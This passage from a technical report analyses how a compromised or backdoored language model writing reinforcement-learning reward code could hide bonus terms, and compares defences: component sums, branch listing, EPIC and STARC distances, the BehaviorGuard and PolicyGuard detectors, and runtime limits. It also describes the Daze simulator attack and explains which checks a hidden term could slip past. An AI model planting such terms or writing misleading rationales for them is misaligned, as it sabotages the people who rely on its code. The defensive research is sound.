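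The protection also depends on what else runs inside the sandbox. Modern simulators run thousands of copies of an environment at once (LEARN-Opt's experiments used 4,096), and sending data to a separate sandbox for every reward would probably slow training considerably. Putting the whole training run inside one sandbox would be easier, but the reward code would then share the sandbox with the programs that compute the fitness score and write the training summary. Malicious code might still be able to tamper with both.

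### Traffic, satellites and power grids

Policies trained on language-model rewards already control some physical robots. Text2Reward's policies ran on a real robot arm, and Hazra and colleagues cite a follow-up to Eureka that got a real four-legged robot to balance. The infrastructure studies described here, which cover traffic signals, satellites, drones and power networks, all report only simulations.

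The drone study has the least thorough checks. *Large Language Model-enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Low-Altitude Economy Networking* (2025) describes a case study in which a language model designed a reward for saving energy. The model added a term for the drone's position, which the hand-written reward lacked. A reward function with a hidden bonus could pass all three checks the paper names: the model's response succeeds, its output is valid JSON (a standard data format), and the reward function returns the right type of value.

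Casas, da Fonseca and Astudillo (2026) tested more thoroughly in *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks*. Their system, LARGE, writes rewards for routing data through a simulated constellation of 140 satellites. One agent designs the reward, and another confirms that the simulator provides every variable the reward uses before writing the code. The search stops when a policy trained briefly on the new reward delivers more data per second than one trained on an expert's reward. The researchers then trained new policies for five times as long and tested them while the satellites moved, to check whether the reward's advantage lasted beyond the short run.

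This is a sensible test for overfitting, but it isn't sensitive to small losses. Over ten runs, the better of the two generated rewards delivered 1,410 megabits per second on average and the expert's delivered 1,452, with standard deviations of about 130. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{132^2 + 133^2}{10}} \approx 59$$

megabits per second. A hidden term that cost 5% of the data in every run, or about 73 megabits per second, could therefore pass as ordinary variation.

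LARGE also has the language model write a document explaining each reward function. This could help a human reviewer, but the explanation comes from the same model that wrote the code. In one of the AKRASIA attacks, a backdoored model wrote a convincing rationale for its tampered output.

*MAESTRO* (Wu, 2025) gives the language model much less freedom. The system trains controllers for 16 junctions in a simulation of Hangzhou's road network. GPT-4o-mini chooses settings for pre-validated templates, such as the weights on delays, queues and signal changes, rather than writing the reward code itself. The templates keep its output within fixed bounds. Each new version of the reward must then pass a syntax check, a trial run in a sandbox and a safety check. After three failures in a row, the system temporarily returns to the simulator's ordinary reward.

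A model that can only choose settings can't add an if-statement for a rare traffic pattern, so it could include a hidden term only if the template already contained a suitable condition. The model could still choose harmful weights. It also writes the traffic scenarios used for training, which gives it some control over how often each situation occurs. An attacker who controls only the reward code lacks that advantage, and it mattered in Ashcraft and Karra's lava experiment. Wu accepts that subtle misalignment remains possible and says human review, formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) or monitoring during operation will be important for deployment.

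In the power-grid studies, the reward has to discourage unsafe operation. In *RL2*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) had a language model write penalties for breaking the voltage and line limits of a local network with solar panels, generators and batteries, and revise them based on how the controller performed in training and testing. An attacker could make a penalty disappear in one rare state. However, Yang and colleagues enforce the equipment's own limits separately, by restricting the controller's actions, so no reward can make the controller set a generator above its maximum output.

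Tu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration*, let experts review part of the reward itself. Their language model scores the controller's behaviour at regular intervals instead of writing reward code. It scores behaviour on a simulated grid against operating rules in ordinary language, and the training program adds that score to a reward based on cost and physical limits. If a score looks questionable, an expert can correct it or change the scoring rules. Tu and colleagues added this step partly because corrupted preference signals can systematically steer a policy away from its intended behaviour.

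Experts review only some of the scores, though, and the program uses each score until it requests another, so a bad score that nobody reviews affects every training step in between. Experts also judge behaviour that has already occurred, so they would have a chance to notice a rule limited to a rare state only if that state came up at a step the model scored.

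## Which added checks would catch a hidden term?

Some useful checks, such as having trusted code add up the reward, would require almost no extra work in a reward-writing loop. Others need a second full search or a good guess about where the trigger state is. Nobody has tried any of them on a hidden term in such a loop, so the case for each is based on arithmetic and on experiments with other kinds of system.

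### Signed inputs and stored prompts

A loop could require a digital signature on the task description, the environment code and every library entry, and keep unsigned text out of its prompts. A signature stops matching if anyone changes the text, so this would block a stranger's library entry or a comment edited after approval. If the training program also signs its logs, an attacker on the connection to the language model can't alter the summary unnoticed. Signing takes little computation, but somebody has to read each item first, and a tired reviewer may approve environment code with a poisoned comment in it.

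Signatures don't help against a compromised language model, which can write a hidden term from a clean prompt. But if the loop also stores every prompt and reply, users who later find a hidden term can trace it to the example, comment or reply where it first appeared. They then know which other reward functions to check.

Marking where log text begins and ends and running reward code in a sandbox are also worth the small effort, although neither checks which behavior the code rewards.

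### A restricted reward language

A loop can limit the model to a fixed list of variables and functions. Ma and colleagues tested a system of this kind, L2R, as a baseline for Eureka. One language model fills in a template describing the motion, and a second turns the description into calls to ready-made reward functions. For the two-handed tasks, the prompt offered three functions for rewarding bringing two things together, moving them apart, or aligning them. All terms had equal weight. With these functions, the model can't write a 6-point bonus for dragging a wedged part, because it can't add conditions or set the size of a reward.

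It also can't express many useful rewards. L2R did about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole but much worse on harder ones, even though Ma and colleagues built its functions from parts of the experts' rewards where they could. One of its reward functions for the running humanoid did no better than the sparse reward, and one for pouring from a kettle succeeded 7% of the time. L2R did worse than even Eureka's first round, when both systems had tried the same number of reward functions.

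A looser rule could allow ordinary arithmetic on approved variables and ban if-statements. That wouldn't be enough, because a smooth formula can do the work of a condition. Take a variable $x$ and the term

$$6\,e^{-1000(x-0.4)^2}$$

It gives 6 points when $x$ is 0.4 and less than 0.001 when $x$ is 0.1 away from that value. The rules would therefore also have to limit steepness. Eureka's benign rewards often use steep exponentials, so a tight limit would reject some good code.

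Eureka's prompt already includes an instruction to use only variables from the environment. A compromised model can disregard that instruction, so a separate program should parse the code and reject anything that breaks the rules. A hidden term could still pass this check if the approved variables include the ones that define its trigger state, such as the position of a part in a bin.

### Listing every branch

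A program can also list each place where the reward formula changes with the state, including limits, minimums and if-statements. A reviewer then notes which part of the task requires each one. A Shadow Hand reward that Ma and colleagues print has three such places. The code finds the fingertip nearest the object, caps the reward for that distance, and applies a penalty only when the object spins faster than a threshold.

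The task description covers only spinning the object to a target orientation with the hand. It includes nothing about fingertips or a speed limit, so a strict reviewer would question all three branches of a benign function. The reviewer's list is probably more useful for choosing states to test later than for rejecting code.

A Eureka search produces 80 candidates, but only the final one needs a full review, unless the loop starts training from an earlier candidate's policy. The reviewer should also check that the code has a term enforcing each of the task's safety requirements, because listing the code's branches won't reveal a penalty that an attacker has removed.

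### Adding up the components

The same Shadow Hand function computes its total as

$$R = 0.5\,r_{\text{rotation}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{distance}} - 0.2\,r_{\text{spin}}$$

but the dictionary it returns contains the three components without their weights. Suppose their values at some step are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The total is 0.53, while the plain sum of the components is 1.4. Nothing is hidden here, so a check that compared the plain sum with the total would raise false alarms constantly.

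With the weights $w_i$, the difference

$$e_t = R_t - \sum_i w_i\,r_{i,t}$$

should be zero at every step, apart from rounding. An unlisted 6-point bonus makes it 6 on the step where the bonus is paid. The loop can require the code to return its weights, or solve for them, since three ordinary steps with sufficiently different values determine three weights.

The loop should compute this difference at every training step and keep the largest value, because an average would hide a bonus that is rarely triggered. The check then covers every unlisted term that could affect what the policy learns. A policy can learn from a bonus only by collecting it, and the difference is nonzero each time it does. If the trigger state never comes up in training, the check finds nothing, but the policy hasn't learned anything from the term either. The check adds a few multiplications per step. The loop can also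 save the state where the difference appeared, so that testers can start episodes there.

Some benign reward functions multiply components together, so no fixed weighted sum of those components matches their output. It is simpler to have the model's code return only the components and a set of fixed weights, and have trusted code add them up. An unlisted term then never reaches the learning algorithm. If the reward needs a product, the model's code has to list that product as a component.

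An attacker would respond by listing the bonus as a component. An average would hide the bin-picking bonus, but a log of single-step maximums would show its 6 points. A legitimate penalty for a rare state would look similar, and a person would have to read the code to tell them apart. The attacker could also put the bonus inside a useful component, such as the reward for a secure grasp, and the sums would still match. Limiting each component to between 0 and 1 would at least restrict the size of the bonus.

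### The path test

Potential-based shaping is safe because its discounted total depends only on the first state, the last state and the number of steps. A pure shaping term must therefore give the same total on any two paths that share all three.

Take a discount factor of 0.9 and two-step paths from a start with potential 0 to an end with potential 10. One path goes through a state with potential 5, the other through a state with potential 2. The first earns

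$$(0.9 \times 5 - 0) + 0.9\,(0.9 \times 10 - 5) = 4.5 + 3.6 = 8.1$$

and the second earns

$$(0.9 \times 2 - 0) + 0.9\,(0.9 \times 10 - 2) = 1.8 + 6.3 = 8.1$$

If someone adds a 6-point bonus to the last step of the second path, its total becomes 13.5. The gap of 5.4 proves that the term is not pure shaping. A tester doesn't need to know the potentials. The test also requires no training, because reward code usually returns a number for made-up states.

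The test only makes sense for code that is supposed to be pure shaping, because most benign rewards contain other terms and would fail it. Even then, it finds a hidden bonus only if one of the paths passes through the trigger state.

Comparing two reward functions by the correlation between their episode totals requires episodes with matching starting states. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) shows that when the starting states differ, suitable shaping can push the correlation towards perfect agreement or complete disagreement, whatever the original rewards were.

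### Distances between reward functions

Gleave and colleagues proposed a better comparison called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first removes any shaping from each reward function:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are random states and $A$ is a random action. Raising the potential of a state lowers the average reward for leaving it, so adding and subtracting these averages cancels the shaping. EPIC then measures the correlation $\rho$ between the two cleaned-up rewards over a sample of transitions, and converts it to a distance between 0 and 1:

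$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Two rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling have a distance of 0. Computing the distance takes little time. In one simple task, a rough estimate for a whole set of reward functions took 17 seconds.

The answer depends on which transitions are in the sample. To show this, Gleave and colleagues designed a reward function called Mirage for a task in which a point moves around a wall to a goal. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way state, where its reward is higher than at the goal. The table compares Mirage with a reward function learned from examples of the true reward.

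| | Mirage | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the true reward, random movement | 0.017 | 0.036 |
| Distance, expert movement | 0.00005 | 0.034 |
| Distance, a mixture of the two | 0.397 | 0.026 |
| True return of policies trained on it | −30.4 | −5.47 |

Policies trained on the true reward averaged −5.19. With only random or only expert movement, EPIC rated the disastrous reward function as closer to the true reward than the good one. Only the mixture of random and expert movement went around the wall often enough, and strayed far enough from the goal, to include the mirage state.

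A sample of ordinary bin-picking steps would have the same problem, because the rare bonus barely affects a correlation. If the honest reward has a standard deviation of 1 point per step, the distance between the honest and tampered rewards, without the correction for shaping, is about 0.007. It rises to about 0.27 if the tester collects a sample in which 1 step in 100 earns the bonus.

EPIC comes with a mathematical guarantee that reflects this weakness. The true reward lost by optimizing $R_B$ instead of $R_A$ is at most

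$$\frac{16K}{1-\gamma}\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2\,D(R_A,R_B)$$

where $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ measures the size of the true reward. The factor $K$ must be large enough to cover any transition that an optimal policy for either reward makes more often than it appears in the sample. If such a policy makes some transition 1,000 times as often, $K$ is at least 1,000. Even with $K=1$, the first factor is 1,600 when $\gamma$ is 0.99, so only a very small distance guarantees much.

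Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, developed a family of distances with stronger guarantees. One version uses the simulator's own dynamics and the value $V^\pi$ of each state under some fixed policy:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big]$$

Here $S'$ is a state that could follow action $a$. The method then scales both rewards to the same size and measures how far apart they are. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and it bounds the worst possible loss from above and below. In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the distance correlated with the loss at 0.856 to 0.873, depending on how the researchers measured size and distance, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

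Estimates in a robot simulator were much rougher. For an arm reaching for a target, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a version that differed only by shaping. The distance should have been 0 but was estimated at about 0.90, while a reward with a second, unwanted target scored 1.26. The estimates ranked the two rewards correctly, but a tester with only one reward function to judge would struggle to set a threshold for flagging it.

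In the bin example, suppose the robot can't influence how often parts get wedged. Switching to a policy that scores higher under the tampered reward can then gain at most $6 \times 0.001 = 0.006$ points per episode from the bonus, so it can lose at most 0.006 points of true reward. Even a distance that tracks average loss correctly should therefore be close to zero here, however harmful the rare episode is.

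In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) point out that EPIC is inaccurate when the sample leaves out most transitions, and they propose extra correction terms for such cases. For example, a grid of 100 cells has at least 10,000 conceivable moves from cell to cell, but an agent that moves one cell at a time makes fewer than 400 of them. Nyanhongo and colleagues also object that estimating STARC's values in large environments can take about as much work as training a policy, though Skalse and colleagues say their method takes little computation.

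All these methods need a trustworthy reward for comparison. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes them as particularly suitable when a data set with ground-truth rewards is available. A reward-writing loop usually has no such reward, since people use the loop to avoid writing one. The methods are more practical for comparing a reward function with a copy that lacks one suspicious term, on a sample that includes the states where that term adds reward.

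### Starting episodes in rare states

With ordinary episodes, a tester would need 640,000 to detect the bin-picking term reliably. If every episode starts with a wedged part, the whole 5-point gap appears each time. With the same standard deviation of 2 points, the number of episodes needed for a gap of two standard errors is

$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 2}{5}\right)^2 = 0.64$$

so one is enough on paper, and five would put the gap at 5.6 standard errors. A tester who watches the robot might not need statistics at all. Watching is also the better method when the reward doesn't measure the harm, as when an arm passes too close to a person.

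A tester can start with the list of branches and, for each condition, set up two episodes that are identical except that the condition holds in only one. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations. Testing each combination five times would take 5,120 episodes, which a simulator running 4,096 copies at once could finish in two batches, though some combinations will be physically impossible. For smooth formulas with no explicit condition, the tester can search for inputs that make a component unusually large.

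The tester also needs to know what the robot should have done. One way to find out is to delete the suspicious branch, train a second policy, and start both policies in the same states. This takes one training run per branch. If the two policies perform the task equally well and differ only in the rare state, someone needs to explain why the branch is there.

Removing the robot's usual best option can expose other problems. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and a faulty reward that still ranks A first but puts C above B. The agent goes to A, so the fault stays hidden until A becomes unreachable and the agent chooses C. In a bin-picking test, the tester could block the robot's normal way of working a part loose.

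As Gleave and colleagues point out, any black-box test can only predict behaviour on the kinds of transitions it has covered. Rare-state tests therefore miss triggers that nobody thought of and that leave no trace in the code, as well as states that the simulator can't reproduce.

### A second reward from another model

If users suspect the language model of hiding a term, they can ask an unrelated model to write a reward for the same task, train a policy on it, and compare the two policies. Comparing the code would be less informative, since reward functions without hidden terms can look very different even for the same task. Repeating the full Eureka procedure would take another 400 training runs, though a single search of 80 runs might be enough.

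The second model should work from a separately written task description. If both models read the same poisoned comment, both may add the hidden term, and their agreement would be falsely reassuring. Rare-state episodes are again best for comparing the policies, because both will probably behave well in common states.

Continuing to train the suspect policy on the new reward takes less compute, but the old behaviour may survive. In *BehaviorGuard*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested plain retraining on policies with planted backdoors. The table shows scores in three Atari games and win rates in two multi-agent tasks. It also includes their method of the same name, which monitors the policy as it runs.

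| Task | No trigger, no defence | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, after retraining | Trigger, with BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445.3 | 33.1 | 309.0 | 517.8 |
| Space Invaders | 722.2 | 114.1 | 752.0 | 783.2 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 18.2 |
| Racing ants | 49.9% | 18.8% | 37.4% | 49.7% |
| Cooperative team (QMIX) | 99.1% | 21.9% | 82.6% | 96.9% |

Retraining worked fully in Space Invaders, partly in three tasks and hardly at all in Pong, where it also lowered the score in trigger-free play from 16.9 to 7.1. Training a policy from random weights takes longer but carries nothing over from the old one.

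### Detecting a backdoored policy

BehaviorGuard compares the policy's action probabilities at each step with their averages in runs known to be clean. For action $k$, let $p_{t,k}$ be its probability at step $t$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ its mean and standard deviation in the clean runs. The drift score is

$$\text{BDS}_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left(\frac{p_{t,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

If the score stays above a threshold for five steps in a row, BehaviorGuard starts replacing the policy's action, half of the time, with the most common action at that time step in clean runs. Detection on the Atari games had an AUC above 0.90. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored case scores higher than a clean one, so 0.5 is chance. Calibration and 1,000 test episodes took 35 minutes, compared with 1.3 to 6.75 hours for three earlier defences.

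Applying this to a newly trained robot would be difficult. The loop may have no earlier policy known to be clean. Repeating the usual action for step 37 could be dangerous if the objects have moved, and an action that does damage in fewer than five steps would be over before the correction began. Yu and colleagues have not yet tested attackers who train the policy to keep its drift score low.

*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model, to 20,000 episodes of the suspect policy in a clean environment. The model's uncertainty rises for combinations of state and action unlike those in the episodes, and PolicyGuard treats high uncertainty as a warning. Its average AUC was 0.856 for triggers added to the image and 0.859 for triggers in an opponent's movements. It also worked when the researchers attached a second, malicious policy with an if-statement, while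 several other detectors performed at about chance level in that set-up.

Guo and Huang tried to evade their own detector by making the malicious actions look more normal. The policy then learned the backdoor only when they poisoned at least 40% of the training data, and above that level its ordinary performance dropped.

Those results come from tests with equal numbers of normal and triggered steps, but a hidden reward term's trigger would be rare. Against Q-Incept, PolicyGuard caught 75% to 80% of triggered steps and wrongly flagged about 10% of normal ones. At 200 steps per episode, that is about 20 false alarms per episode, or about 20,000 false alarms for a single real one over 1,000 bin-picking episodes.

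A natural trigger would also appear in the episodes used to learn normal behaviour. Even in an environment with no tampering, about 20 of the 20,000 episodes would include a wedged part, so the detector could learn the planted behaviour as normal for the policy. Both sets of experiments used triggers that an attacker introduces, so they don't show how well either detector would do against a hidden reward term.

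### Limits during operation

A robot can also have limits that its policy can't override. A separate controller can cap speed and force or keep the arm inside a fixed area, and an interlock can cut the power when someone opens a gate. Software can also check each action before the robot carries it out. This approach, called shielding, inspired BehaviorGuard's corrections. In the bin example, a limit on the force against the wall might stop the robot from dragging a wedged part, whatever reward it had learned from.

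These limits can prevent harm even if no one finds the hidden term, but only harm that an engineer has anticipated. A robot that puts one type of part in the wrong box may never break a limit. Tighter limits prevent more harm but also interrupt more legitimate work, and each installation needs its own. Where possible, the limits should use different sensors and code from the reward, since a language model that wrote both the reward and the safety check could put the same gap in both.

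### Backdoors that leave the reward alone

An attacker who supplies the simulator can plant a backdoor without changing the reward. Rathbun and colleagues did this in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, published in February 2026, with an attack called Daze. The simulator occasionally adds a trigger to the robot's observations. If the policy responds with the attacker's chosen action, training continues normally. If it responds with any other action, the simulator replaces its commands with random actions for several steps.

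Random actions usually earn little reward, so the policy learns to follow the trigger. The reward function scores what happened accurately throughout, and the attacker never needs to see the function.

On three MuJoCo tasks with the trigger in 1% of steps, policies took the attacker's action 92% to 99% of the time. Their normal returns were at most about 6% below those of clean policies. Two reward-altering attacks, adapted for continuous movement, reached at most 66% on the same tasks. The MuJoCo trigger was artificial, an extra number at the end of the observations, but the researchers also trained policies with physical triggers for two real robots. One robot drove into another at an intersection, and the other, which was carrying a ball to a table, turned sharply and dropped it.

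Every check on the reward function would pass in this case, because the tampering is in the simulator and the reward function contains no hidden term. Training a new policy on a second reward from another model wouldn't help if it used the same simulator. The trigger wouldn't appear in the list of branches, and a detector that needs clean runs couldn't get them from the tampered simulator.

Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose code users can inspect, but they warn that inspection can miss an attack. Many simulators deliberately vary the physics during training, and an attacker could hide Daze among those variations. Users could also replay recorded actions in a second simulator and look for steps where the commands don't explain the robot's movement. Independent limits during operation would still apply. For example, a separate distance sensor that cut the motors might have prevented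 the collision.

An attacker can also add a backdoor after training. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) describes editing a trained policy's weights so that a trigger in the input activates a path through the network to the attacker's chosen action. No check on the reward or the simulator can detect this edit. If the user signed the policy file straight after training, checking the signature would reveal the change.

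### A ranking by cost and coverage

The order below is a judgement about what to add first. No experiment has compared these checks.

| Order | Check | Cost | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trusted code adds up the listed components and records their maximums | A few lines of code | Every unlisted term; some listed ones |
| 2 | List the branches and start episodes in those states | Hours of a person's time and thousands of simulated episodes | Most terms with a visible condition |
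| 3 | Independent limits in operation | Engineering for each installation | Any cause, including Daze, but only anticipated harm |
| 4 | Signed inputs and stored prompts | Low, apart from careful reading | Outside tampering with text and logs |
| 5 | Restricted reward language | Cheap to run, but worse rewards for hard tasks | Most conditional terms, if a program enforces the rules |
| 6 | Second reward from another model | Up to a full new search | A compromised model, if the inputs are separate |
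| 7 | Policy backdoor detector | Clean runs and many false alarms | Some backdoors from any source; doubtful for natural triggers |
| 8 | Path test, EPIC and STARC | Seconds to hours, plus a trusted reward for the two distances | Terms that pay within the chosen sample |

The first two checks should be used together, because requiring every term to appear in the list of components makes the branches easier to find and test. For a simple task with serious consequences, such as opening a valve, the restricted language should rank first, since it would probably reduce performance only slightly.
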